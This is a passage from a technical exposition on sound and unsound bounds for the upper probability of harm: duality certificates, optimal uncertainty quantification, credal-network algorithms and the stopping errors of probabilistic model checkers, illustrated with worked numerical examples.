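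Weak duality means that every permitted choice of a and b gives an outer bound. The line 3x gives 0.03, the line 0.5 + x gives 0.51, and the constant 1 gives the useless bound of 1. An analyst who stops searching among valid lines early therefore still has an outer bound, while one who stops searching among distributions early may underestimate the upper probability. The pair (a, b) is also a certificate, which can be checked by verifying the inequality and doing one short calculation.

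*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) surveys decision-making when the distribution is known only to belong to a set. It proves weak duality for sets defined by limits on averages. Strong duality, which means the best dual bound equals the upper probability, needs further conditions. Where strong duality fails, the best dual bound is greater than the upper probability but still sound.

With more information about X, the analyst can use other curves. If the mean of X² is at most 0.002, the curve 4x², which is also at least the harm indicator everywhere, lowers the bound to 0.008. This bound cannot be lowered under these two limits, because a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.008, and 0 otherwise, satisfies both.

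### Checking the inequality on a grid

The dual problem is called semi-infinite because it has only two unknowns but one inequality for each of the infinitely many values of x. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) treats it as a robust optimization problem, in which a constraint must hold for every value that an uncertain quantity can take. A program could instead check only a handful of values. The example below does this for the line (5/3)x on a grid with a spacing of 0.2.

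| x | Harm indicator | (5/3)x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 |

The line satisfies the inequality at all six points and gives a bound of 0.01 × 5/3, or about 0.0167. This bound is false, since the two-point distribution gives harm a probability of 0.02. The inequality fails between 0.5 and 0.6, and at x = 0.5 the line's height is only 0.83.

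The false bound is the correct bound for a problem in which losses can take only the six grid values. The worst distribution in that problem puts probability 1/60, or about 0.0167, on a loss of 0.6. Dropping inequalities from the dual problem has the same effect as removing loss values from the original problem. The smallest bound that passes a grid check is therefore an inner estimate, although people use the method to get outer bounds.

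A finer grid reduces the error but may not remove it. With a spacing of 0.03, the first harmful grid point is 0.51 and the smallest bound that passes is 0.0196. A spacing of 0.1 gives the right answer because the grid happens to include 0.5. Here 0.5 is clearly the value to check, but in a complicated model the analyst may not know where harm begins.

The analyst can fix the method by checking the intervals between grid points. Harm occurs somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and on that interval the line bx is never lower than 0.4b. Requiring 0.4b to be at least 1 gives b = 2.5 and a bound of 0.025. This bound has a slack of 0.005, but it is sound. (For polynomials in several variables, semidefinite relaxations can prove such inequalities without a grid.)

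### Reducing the problem to a few points

Real systems have several uncertain inputs and a complicated rule for when they fail, so a good line is harder to guess. Owhadi and colleagues proposed a general procedure called optimal uncertainty quantification. In this procedure, a scenario pairs a distribution of the inputs with a response function, which turns inputs into an outcome. The analyst defines the set of admissible scenarios, those consistent with everything known about the system, then computes the largest and smallest probabilities of failure in that set.

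Such a set usually has infinitely many dimensions, but a theorem reduces the search for the worst case to distributions on a few points. To see why, suppose a distribution with a fixed mean puts positive probability on three loss values. The three probabilities must sum to one and produce the fixed mean, so there is only one way to shift probability among the values, forward or in reverse. The probability of harm changes linearly with the shift, so in at least one direction it doesn't fall. Shifting in that direction until one of the probabilities reaches zero leaves two values and a probability of harm at least as high as before.

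With several independent inputs, the analyst can apply this argument to one input at a time while holding the distributions of the others fixed. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (Stenger, Gamboa and colleagues, 2019) explains that, given N pieces of information about the averages of an input, the analyst can treat that input as taking at most N + 1 values. A limit on an average that involves all the inputs raises this maximum by one for each input. The reduction does not change the upper probability, even if the response function has jumps.

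The reduced problem may still be hard to solve. A mixture of two distributions with independent inputs usually has dependent inputs, so the set of such distributions is not convex, and a search can get stuck at a local maximum. *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013) gives conditions under which the problem becomes a finite convex one, where every local maximum is also a global one. Owhadi and colleagues expect some problems that don't meet such conditions to be computationally difficult.

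### A steel ball and a steel plate

Their main example comes from a gun range at the California Institute of Technology, which fires steel balls 1.778 mm across at steel plates. The plate is 1.524 to 2.667 mm thick, it tilts by up to 30 degrees, and the ball travels at 2.1 to 2.8 km/s. Owhadi and colleagues take the gunner's side, so failure means that the ball doesn't perforate the plate. They fitted a formula for the area of the hole to 56 experiments:

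area = 10.39 × (h/1.778)^0.476 × (cos θ)^1.03 × [tanh(v/v₀ − 1)]^0.468.

Here h is the thickness in millimeters, θ is the tilt and v is the speed. The ballistic limit v₀ = 0.579 × [h/(cos θ)^0.448]^1.40 is the speed below which no hole forms. The analyst knows that the three inputs are independent and that the mean area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm², but does not know the inputs' distributions.

The limit on the mean area involves all three inputs, so the worst case needs at most two values of each. A computer search over these values and their probabilities gave 37.9% as the upper probability of failure. In the worst case it found, the tilt is always zero and the speed is always 2.289 km/s, which is the ballistic limit for the thickest plate. The plate has the greatest thickness with probability 0.379 and the smallest with probability 0.621.

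The table below gives their results under different information.

| What the analyst knows | Upper probability of failure | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area, independence, and how far each input can move the area | at most 66.4% | McDiarmid's inequality |
| The same | 43.7% | Exact solution of the optimization problem |
| Mean area, independence and the formula | 37.9% | Computer search |
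| Also that the median speed is 2.45 km/s | 30.0% | Computer search |
| Also that the median tilt is 15 degrees | 36.5% | Computer search |
| Also that the tilt is always 30 degrees | 28.0% | Computer search |

Each of the last three rows adds one fact to those in the third row. If the inputs were uniformly distributed over their ranges, the probability of failure would be 3.8%. Owhadi and colleagues attribute the large difference between 3.8% and the upper probabilities to a lack of information, not a weak method.

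### What the search proves

Owhadi and colleagues write the 37.9% with an equals sign that has "num" above it, as they do for every figure that comes from an algorithm rather than a theorem. The reduced problem provably has the same upper probability as the original, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that their search finds it.

*The optimal uncertainty algorithm in the mystic framework* (McKerns, Owhadi and colleagues, 2012) describes the search, which uses differential evolution. It holds 40 trial solutions, alters them using differences between other trials, and keeps the improvements. It stops once the best value has changed by less than 0.0001 over ten iterations. A search stuck at a poor local maximum would also meet this condition.

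There is some evidence that this search did not get stuck at a local optimum. When Owhadi and colleagues allowed up to five values for each input, the search again settled on two thicknesses, one tilt and one speed. They also report that they had not yet seen mathematically distinct optima. These findings make it less likely that the search fell far short of the true maximum, but they do not rule it out.

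The search proves that the upper probability is at least about 37.9%, because the worst case it found belongs to the set of allowed distributions. In that distribution, the thin plate gets a hole of about 8.85 mm² and the thick one gets none, so the mean area is 0.621 × 8.85, or about 5.5 mm², the smallest mean allowed. Two evaluations of the formula are enough to check this.

For an outer bound, the 43.7% is a natural candidate. It is the upper probability for a larger set, in which the analyst knows only how far each input can move the area when the others stay fixed. These distances are 8.86 mm² for thickness, 7.20 for speed and 4.17 for tilt, and for these values the theorem reduces to

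(8.86 + 7.20 − 5.5)² / (4 × 8.86 × 7.20) ≈ 0.437.

However, each distance is a maximum, and Owhadi and colleagues found all three by optimization. If the optimization missed a true maximum, the theorem would still be correct, but the 43.7% could be too low. For example, if the distance for thickness were really 9.2, the result would be 44.8%.

The straight-line method gives an outer bound without a search. The area falls with tilt and rises with speed, so it is largest at zero tilt and 2.8 km/s. Increasing the thickness raises one factor of the formula and lowers another. If we split the thickness range into 1,000 equal intervals and evaluate each factor at whichever end of the interval makes it larger, every product is below 9.5 mm², so the area is too. The failure indicator is therefore at most 1 − area/9.5 for all inputs. Since the mean area is at least 5.5 mm², the probability of failure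 is at most 1 − 5.5/9.5, which is 42.2% after rounding up.

The upper probability is thus between about 37.9% and 42.2%. The outer bound does not use independence, so much of the gap may come from looseness in that bound. If the safety threshold were 40%, an analyst who trusted the search's value of 37.9% would certify the system, even though the upper probability could still be above 40%. Neither value accounts for errors in the fitted formula.

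An incomplete search can also lead an analyst to reject a system without good reason. Owhadi and colleagues apply the same three-way rule as BEAVER to the lower and upper probabilities of failure, and call the open case "cannot decide". If the search for the lower probability stops at a value that is too high, or the search for the upper probability stops at one that is too low, the interval between them looks too narrow. The analyst may then accept or reject the system when the right answer is "cannot decide".

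### Searches that fell short

Stenger, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification on moment class using canonical moments*, found that the software used to compute the 37.9% can miss the optimum on other problems. They compared it with their own method on a flood model with four inputs, fixing the mean of each. Both programs used the same solver and ran for about 30 minutes, but the older one found less extreme distributions. It had to adjust each trial solution to satisfy the limits on the means, which could push points outside their permitted ranges. It rejected the trial when this happened, so much of the search was wasted.

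Their method describes each distribution by its canonical moments, numbers between 0 and 1 that give the position of each average within the range the earlier averages allow. Every choice of the free numbers gives a permitted distribution, so the program never rejects one. This improves the search a good deal, but the solver is still differential evolution, and its result is an inner estimate.

Stenger and colleagues also applied the method to a simulation of a nuclear reactor losing coolant. One run takes about 20 minutes, so they replaced the simulation with a statistical approximation fitted to 1,000 runs, and kept 9 of its 27 inputs. With two averages fixed for each input, a single trial distribution has 3^9, or 19,683, combinations of values to evaluate. The older software again did worse. They acknowledge that the approximation adds uncertainty that their calculation leaves out, so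 even finding the exact maximum would not bound the risk in the original simulation.

Jin and Sun (2025) are less careful about wording in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, which extends the method to cases where engineers know averages within separate parts of each input's range. They call their results "rigorous" bounds and suggest using the upper bounds as conservative criteria for safe design. The bounds are rigorously defined, but they compute the values by differential evolution, capped at 100 to 200 iterations.

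In large problems, Jin and Sun also estimate the probability of failure by simulation. With five inputs, eight parts per input and two averages per part, one trial distribution would need nearly eight million evaluations, so they sample combinations instead. They report a relative error below 1%, which measures the effect of this sampling but does not measure how far the search is from the true maximum. As with two-level Monte Carlo, the reported value may be above or below the upper probability.

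One special case in their paper needs no search over distributions. If engineers know only the probability of each part of each input's range, the parts combine into boxes, and the upper probability of failure is the total probability of the boxes that contain at least one failure. The analyst still has to find those boxes. Concluding that a box contains no failure after testing a few points repeats the mistake of the grid, because the tests could miss a small region of failure between the points, which would make the total too low.

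### The error from using finitely many constraints

All these methods describe a credal set by a few limits on averages. The largest set that satisfies those limits is called the natural extension. The true set may be smaller, because an expert may know more than the analyst wrote down. The natural extension contains the true set, so its upper probability is an outer bound. *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions* (Škulj, 2018) shows how to compute the most by which this bound can exceed the true upper probability when there are finitely many outcomes. Škulj replaces the credal set with a finite list of constraints, whereas Troffaes had studied the error from replacing it with a finite list of distributions.

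The method assumes that each limit is exact, meaning that some distribution in the true set reaches it. The natural extension is a solid with one flat face for each limit that matters. The true set must touch every face that comes from a stated limit. For each of these faces, the true upper probability of harm is therefore at least the smallest probability of harm on that face. The analyst computes these minimums and keeps the largest.

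Suppose the loss can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the largest mean in the true set is exactly 0.01. The natural extension gives an upper probability of 0.02, as before. On the face where the mean equals 0.01, the probability of harm is lowest, at 0.01, when every harmful loss is 1. The true upper probability is therefore between 0.01 and 0.02, so the slack is at most 0.01.

Suppose the analyst adds a second exact limit, that a loss of 1 has probability at most 0.004. The outer bound remains 0.02. Among distributions with a mean of exactly 0.01, the lowest probability of harm is now 0.016, which combines a loss of 1 with probability 0.004 and a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.012. The second limit therefore cuts the largest possible slack from 0.01 to 0.004.

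If the limits are valid but not exact, the outer bound still holds. The estimate of the slack no longer does, because the true set might be far from every face.

Škulj also computes the largest error over all quantities, scaled by the size of the quantity. This requires comparing pairs of extreme points of the natural extension by solving a small quadratic program for each pair. The straight-line distance between two extreme points is a simpler upper bound on the error but can be much too large. For one pair in a worked example with three outcomes, the distance is 0.3191, while the correct figure is 0.2089.

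The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of outcomes. Škulj tested ten randomly generated sets of each size, with limits on the probability of every event.

| Outcomes | Average number of extreme points | Average number of quadratic programs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 124.2 |
| 5 | 101.2 | 1,697 |
| 6 | 592.3 | 31,180 |
| 7 | 2,744.7 | 586,728 |

These counts already include a shortcut that skips pairs which cannot affect the answer. For seven outcomes, it removes 85% of the work.

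For each extreme point, the algorithm finds the largest distance to each face and keeps the smallest of these distances. An analyst can save more time by skipping some faces, since this cannot lower the smallest distance and the reported error is still a valid upper limit. Skipping some extreme points may miss the one with the largest error, which would make the reported error too low.

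## Upper probabilities in credal networks

The steel plate had three independent inputs. Larger systems can have dozens of variables, each depending directly on only a few others. Engineers often describe such systems with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a variable to one that depends directly on it. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. For every combination of the parents' values, the engineer states a probability distribution for the node. The probability that all the variables take a given set of values is then the product of the corresponding local probabilities, one from each node.

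A credal network has the same graph as a Bayesian network but allows a set of probability distributions wherever the Bayesian network has one. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, introduce the idea with a US intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". When asked for a number, the analysts who wrote it gave odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. An attack depended on a decision to invade, which depended on whether the Yugoslav regime changed. A credal network lets analysts give a range of probabilities for each step.

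### Every combination of local choices

Choosing one distribution from each local set turns a credal network into an ordinary Bayesian network. The strong extension is the set of all joint distributions that such choices can produce, together with their mixtures. Mixtures cannot raise the upper probability, so checking combinations of the local sets' extreme points is enough. Mauá and Cozman prove that this remains true when the harm probability is conditional on observed variables.

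For example, two warehouse robots each enter aisle 1 or aisle 2, and harm occurs if they enter the same one. Robot A picks aisle 1 with probability a, between 0.1 and 0.6. Robot B picks it with probability b, between 0.3 and 0.9. The choices are independent, so

P(H) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Each local set has two extreme points, which gives four combinations.

| a | b | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
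| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

The upper probability of harm is 0.66.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. In *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, first published in 2003, da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos consider a network with three nodes, X → Y ← Z. Each variable has four values and each local set has four extreme points. X and Z have one local set each, but Y has one for each of the 16 pairs of values its parents can take. The network therefore has 18 local sets and 4^18 combinations of extreme points, or about 69 billion. Their main test network would have 3^69 combinations, about 8 × 10^32, if every variable had three values and every local set had three extreme points.

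These counts can overstate the difficulty. To find how probable a given value of Y can be, we can choose from each of Y's 16 sets separately the extreme point that makes that value most probable. This leaves only 4 × 4 combinations for X and Z to compare. In most larger networks, as with the robots, the best choice in one place depends on choices elsewhere, so this shortcut is not enough.

### Changing one distribution at a time

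Da Rocha and colleagues propose three algorithms, the first of which is a local search. It starts with one extreme point from every local set and computes the probability of harm. It then takes the local sets in turn, tries every extreme point of the current one while holding the rest fixed, and keeps the point that gives the highest probability. The search ends when a full round brings no improvement, which must happen eventually because every change raises the probability of harm and the number of combinations is finite.

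The result is the harm probability of a member of the strong extension, so it is an inner estimate. For the robots, suppose the search starts at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, where harm has probability 0.18. If it adjusts robot A first, it moves a to 0.6 and reaches 0.58. Moving b to 0.3 would then lower the value to 0.46, and moving a back would lower it to 0.18, so the search stops 0.08 short of the maximum. If it adjusts robot B first, it moves b to 0.3 and reaches 0.66, the true maximum. With a safety limit of 0.6, adjusting robot A first would make the robots look acceptable. Da Rocha and colleagues note that some orders may be better than others, but the search gives no sign of whether it used a good one.

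This version needs a list of extreme points, which may be very long even for a simple set. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2014) describes a set that is defined by upper limits on the probabilities of m values and has 2^m extreme points, or about a million when m is 20.

Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015) avoid the list in *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*. Their method fixes the local distributions of every variable except one, which makes the remaining problem linear. A linear program then finds the best distributions for that variable directly from the constraints, and the method moves to the next variable. Mauá and Cozman report that it was more accurate than earlier approximate methods in preliminary experiments.

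Each linear program's solution is provably optimal, but only over changes to one variable. A natural starting point is the center of each local set, which for the robots is a = 0.35 and b = 0.6. If the method adjusts A first from there, it again stops at 0.58.

Antonucci and colleagues also use the method to choose between options. A criterion called maximality rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Testing this means finding the alternative's smallest advantage across the set. An incomplete search may miss the distributions under which the alternative is worse, which can lead to rejecting an option that should have been kept.

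### Passing intervals through the network

The second algorithm gives an outer bound. It improves on Tessem's A/R algorithm for polytrees, which are networks with no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. A/R replaces every local set with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each value, then passes such limits from node to node. It tightens the limits with the two operations it is named after, annihilation and reinforcement, which use the fact that probabilities sum to one.

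For the robots, A/R first finds limits for each pair of aisles. The probability that A enters aisle 1 and B enters aisle 2 is at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of the reverse is at least 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The robots avoid each other only in these two cases, so the probability of harm is at most 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. This bound is sound but has a slack of 0.21, because the limit of 0.01 requires a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the limit of 0.12 requires a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and no member of the set satisfies both.

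The new algorithm, A/R+, avoids this particular loss. When several messages meet at a node, it turns their intervals back into credal sets and combines the extreme points exactly, using a method from Rocha and Cozman (2002). It then reduces the result to intervals and passes them on. It gives 0.66 for the robots.

An interval fully describes the credal set of a two-valued variable, but replacing the set with an interval for each value can lose information when there are three or more values. Suppose the set arriving at a node has two extreme points, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and the probability of harm is 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three values respectively. The extreme points give harm probabilities of 0.35 and 0.5, so the upper probability is 0.5. The intervals also allow (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), which raises it to 0.55. For this reason, Cano, Gómez and colleagues (2007) prefer to work with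 general convex sets.

Da Rocha and colleagues prove that the A/R+ intervals always contain the true ones and never extend beyond those of A/R. If the exact combination at a node involves too many extreme points, A/R+ uses the A/R step there, which makes the bound looser but still sound. They measured the error in the upper probability of one event, using randomly generated credal sets on their test network.

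| Values per variable | Extreme points per set | Networks | Mean error, A/R | Mean error, A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The errors are relative to the correct value. If the correct value were 0.40, an error of 0.38 would mean that A/R reported about 0.55, and an error of 0.03 that A/R+ reported about 0.41. A/R+ had a smaller advantage in a test on a different variable in the same network. With three values and two extreme points, the average distance between the lower and upper limits fell only from 0.47 to 0.39.

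### Closing the gap by branch and bound

The third algorithm uses the other two to find the exact answer. It divides the problem into parts by fixing one local set at each of its extreme points in turn, and computes an outer bound for each part with A/R+. If a part's outer bound is no higher than the best value already found, the algorithm discards that part, because nothing in it can improve on that value. Otherwise it divides the part again.

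Suppose the local search for the robots has stopped at 0.58. Branch and bound splits the problem into a = 0.1 and a = 0.6. For a = 0.6 the A/R+ bound is 0.58, so that half cannot contain a higher value. For a = 0.1 the bound is 0.66, and trying both values of b finds a member that reaches it. This proves that 0.66 is the maximum, which the local search missed. With A/R, the bounds for the two halves would be 0.72 and 0.82, and the algorithm could discard neither.

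The same effect appears in the larger experiments, which counted how many parts the algorithm had to examine on average.

| Values, extreme points | Combinations | Parts examined with A/R | Parts examined with A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 3,357 | 366 |
| 3, 3 | 3^21 (10.5 billion) | 254,559 | 7,271 |
| 4, 2 | 2^35 (34 billion) | 527,757 | 37,144 |

Branch and bound also solved the three-node network with 69 billion combinations almost instantly. In another query, with up to 3^50 extreme points (about 7 × 10^23), it found the exact upper probability after examining 4,634 of them.

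As with BEAVER, an analyst can stop the algorithm early and still have a sound result. The upper probability is at most the larger of the best value found and the highest outer bound among the remaining parts.

De Campos and Cozman (2007), in *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming*, rewrote the problem so that standard optimization software could solve it. Each extreme point has a variable that is 1 if the solution uses that point and 0 otherwise. The software obtains outer bounds by relaxing the problem to allow values in between. Mauá and Cozman judge that specialized algorithms are still faster, and they warn that solvers for a related formulation, which works directly with products of probabilities, are numerically unstable. A bound that holds in exact arithmetic may fail if the solver's rounding errors exceed the margin allowed for them.

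### What the small errors show

In the query with 3^50 possible extreme points, the local search had a relative error of 0.002 and A/R+ had a relative error of 0.015. If the upper probability had been 0.5, the search would have returned 0.499 and A/R+ would have returned 0.5075. Da Rocha and colleagues also report that the search found the exact answer in most of their medium-sized networks.

These results are good evidence that local search is a useful heuristic, but they come from networks on which branch and bound could finish. Branch and bound could usually handle polytrees with up to 10 variables. For harder networks, where it would be most useful to know how far local search falls short, there was no exact answer to compare against. Estrada Lugo (2019), in *Pseudo credal networks for inference with probability intervals*, still described branch and bound as reliable but computationally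 demanding for moderately large networks.

The credal sets were random too, with extreme points spread evenly over the space of distributions. Safety models often contain strict logical rules, such as harm occurring exactly when both robots choose the same aisle, and random sets like these will almost never contain one. The robots' rule produced a relative shortfall of 12% with only two imprecise variables. An average over random networks is weak evidence of how likely such a shortfall is in a designed network.

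For the larger networks, da Rocha and colleagues found that the gap between the local search and A/R+ was usually very small. This is better evidence of the search's accuracy than its errors on the solved networks, because the search can fall short on a network by no more than that network's gap. An analyst with a new network should therefore compute both values. If the safety limit lies between them, the search's past accuracy does not show whether the upper probability exceeds the limit, and the analyst needs branch and bound or a tighter outer bound.

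### How hard exact answers are

No algorithm can find the exact upper probability in every credal network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the network's size) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) summarizes how the difficulty depends on the graph and on the definition of independence used.

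| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree (at most one parent per node) | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Polytree | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any graph | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. NP^PP is harder still, because evaluating one candidate can require adding up a huge number of cases. Polytrees in which every variable has two values are an exception under strong independence, since an algorithm called 2U computes their upper probabilities in polynomial time. But Mauá and colleagues later proved in the 2014 paper that this computation is NP-hard even in trees if one variable may have three values and the rest have two.

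So far we have assumed strong independence. Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition, under which learning robot B's choice can change robot A's probability but not its range of 0.1 to 0.6. This condition allows more joint distributions, so its upper probability is an outer bound on the upper probability under strong independence. For the robots, the bound is about 0.753, while the true value is 0.66.

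In trees, this gives a polynomial-time outer bound for an NP-hard problem. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) reports that for about ten years the only general method under epistemic irrelevance was a linear program practical only for very small networks. It says that algorithms for trees then changed researchers' opinion of the approach.

These hardness results rule out a fast method that is always exact, but not fast approximations with a proven error bound. *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) starts from an exact algorithm that removes variables one by one. For each combination of local choices, the algorithm keeps a pair of functions, the first for cases with harm and the second for cases without. It discards a pair if another pair's first function is at least as large and its second is no larger. The approximate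 version also discards pairs that are only slightly better than a remaining one, and keeps the total error this causes within a chosen ε.

Adding the guaranteed error to the result gives an outer bound, much as adding L × r did for a complete covering. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε if the graph is close enough to a tree and each variable has a limited number of values. According to Mauá and Cozman, the approximate version takes about as long as the exact one in practice.

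Other fast methods lack such a guarantee. Loopy 2U applies the 2U messages to networks with loops and repeats them until they converge. The interval it returns is not guaranteed to contain the true one. For credal models in the form of circuits, Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020) give algorithms whose results are either exact or too wide, and another algorithm that determines which is the case.

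### Replacing a credal set with a simpler one

Interval propagation replaces a complicated set of distributions with a simpler one. A more precise replacement keeps the lower probability of every event, not just of single values, and contains every distribution that satisfies those bounds. It is the smallest set defined by lower probabilities that contains the original. For a variable with m values, it has at most m! extreme points (24 for four values), however many the original had.

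This replacement suits credal networks because most algorithms for them return only lower and upper probabilities. An analyst can use these to build a set for the variable of interest and then apply decision rules that need a whole set. But the lower probabilities must be exact or too low. If the local search stops at 0.58 for the robots' upper probability of harm, the corresponding lower probability of no harm is 0.42, while the true value is 0.34. A set built from 0.42 excludes the worst case, although an outer approximation should include it.

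Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, found a less obvious way for a replacement to fail. An analyst defines a belief function by assigning masses to sets of values, with the masses summing to one. Mass on a single value is ordinary probability, while mass on a larger set may belong to any of its members. The lower limit on a value's probability is the mass on that value alone, and the upper limit is the total mass of all sets that contain it.

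They applied such functions to chains, networks in which each variable has at most one parent and one child. They cited a result that essentially implies that the joint model built from belief functions is a conservative bound on the credal network, then showed that this guarantee does not hold for the limits for a single variable.

In their counterexample, variable A has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. The analyst puts mass 0.2 on each value, 0.1 on the pair {1, 2} and 0.1 on the pair {3, 4}. This reproduces all four intervals exactly. Suppose the next variable in the chain is harm, with upper probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 given the four values of A. The worst case gives values 1 and 2 as much probability as possible:

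0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48.

The belief-function method handles a pair by multiplying the probabilities of no harm across its members. The lower limit on no harm is then

0.2 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.54,

so the reported upper limit on harm is 0.46, which is too low. (Sangalli and colleagues state the example for lower probabilities, as 0.54 against a true 0.52.)

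The masses match the limits on single values but not those on pairs. They give {3, 4} a total probability of at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, but the worst-case distribution gives it only 0.4, so the replacement set leaves that distribution out. If the joint model had contained every distribution that the original intervals allow, its limits for harm would have been valid, for the same reason that the relaxation of the first warehouse problem was sound.

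Sangalli and colleagues repair the method by giving each single value a mass equal to its lower limit and assigning the remaining mass to sets that contain all the values or all but one. They prove that the resulting limits are conservative for chains of any length. Some intervals, including those in the counterexample, are too narrow for this choice and have to be widened first. With the widening that loosens the bound least, the upper limit on harm becomes about 0.497, which is sound and has a slack of 0.017.

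Sangalli and colleagues also tried to find the masses that give the tightest limits. Without restrictions, this optimization can select masses like those in the counterexample, whose limits look tight because they are wrong. Choosing the tightest of several bounds is safe only if all of them are sound, so they added a constraint that rules out masses that give unsound bounds.

Exact answers are easy to compute for chains, so Sangalli and colleagues could compare them with the repaired intervals, which are sound but wider. After one step, the repaired intervals were on average 19% wider than the exact ones for two-valued variables. For eight-valued variables, they were 60% wider with the simple repair and 32% wider with the optimized masses. Over longer chains, they settled at about 40% wider for two-valued variables and became about twice as wide as the exact ones for five-valued variables.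 They conclude that the approach is often too imprecise to be practical outside special cases such as two-valued variables.

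## Probabilistic model checkers that stop too early

The credal networks described so far had a fixed number of variables. Many systems run for no fixed number of steps, like a communication protocol that resends a message until it gets through. Engineers analyze such systems with probabilistic model checkers, programs that take a mathematical model of a system and compute, for instance, the highest probability that it ever fails. For many years, the best-known ones approached that maximum from below and stopped by a rule that did not bound the error.

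The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, one or more actions in each state, and for each action a probability distribution over the next state. A policy, or scheduler, is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy fixes the probability of every course of events, so the policies together define a credal set. The upper probability of harm is the maximum probability of reaching a harmful state under any policy. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, explain that verification normally treats the choice of actions as adversarial, because the aim is to show that even the worst choices keep the risk below a threshold.

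Policies may randomize or depend on the past, but some policy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the maximum probability. Only finitely many such policies need comparing, though a model with two actions in each of 40 states has about a trillion.

### Value iteration

Value iteration finds the maximum without listing policies. It keeps one number for each state, starting with 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others. In each round, it averages the numbers of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and gives each state the highest average that any of its actions achieves. After k rounds, a state's number is the highest probability with which any policy reaches harm within k steps. The number never falls from one round to the next, and it never exceeds the true maximum because it leaves out harm that happens after step k.

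Most programs stop when no number changes by more than some tolerance, typically 10^−6. The change may be absolute or relative to the number's current size.

Suppose that in each step a machine fails harmfully with probability 10^−7, shuts down safely with probability 10^−7, and otherwise keeps running. It will eventually fail or shut down, and the two are equally likely, so the probability of harm is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate for the running state from 0 to 10^−7. This change is smaller than 10^−6, so the absolute rule stops the iteration and the program reports 10^−7, which is five million times too low.

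The relative rule does better but is still far off. If the current number is x, the next one is

x(1 − 2 × 10^−7) + 10^−7 = x + 10^−7(1 − 2x).

The rule stops the program once 10^−7(1 − 2x)/x is at most 10^−6, which happens when x reaches 1/12, or about 0.083. If the number of rounds isn't capped, the program stops after about 912,000 rounds and reports a sixth of the true value.

Both rules measure how fast the computed value is changing, which is a poor guide to how far it still is from the true value. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that the tolerance has "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error. The machine offers no choice of action, so its credal set contains a single distribution, and the shortfall comes entirely from stopping early.

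### Errors in established tools

Haddad and Monmege (2014), in *Reachability in MDPs*, demonstrated the problem in PRISM, a widely used model checker. Their example is a row of 21 states with the target at one end and a dead end at the other. The process starts in the middle and moves to either side with equal probability. At each later step, it either moves one place further out or returns to the middle, again with equal probability. By symmetry, it reaches the target with probability 0.5. With a tolerance of 10^−3, PRISM returned 0.000977 under the absolute rule and 0.198 under the relative rule. It reported that value iteration had converged, and gave no warning.

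*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tried a 41-state version on three model checkers, and all three failed. MRMC returned 0 and PRISM returned about 0.1943.

Baier and colleagues also checked PRISM's results on 294 standard benchmark problems, since a chain built to cause trouble is weak evidence about ordinary models. They compared each result with the exact answer where one was available, and otherwise with the output of a method that bounds the answer from both sides. With the absolute rule and a tolerance of 10^−6, PRISM was off by more than the tolerance on 67 problems. Of the 184 problems whose answer was a probability, it was off by more than 10^−6 on 34 and by more than 10^−4 on four, but never by more than 10^−3. Errors of this size would rarely change a decision about safety.

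The reassurance is limited, because the same group found a much larger error in separate work on a model of an error handler. Value iteration gave a probability of 0.328597, and the two-sided method gave 0.687089. If this had been a probability of harm with a limit of 0.5, value iteration would have wrongly passed the system. Users cannot tell from the output of value iteration whether a model has an error like this or a harmless one.

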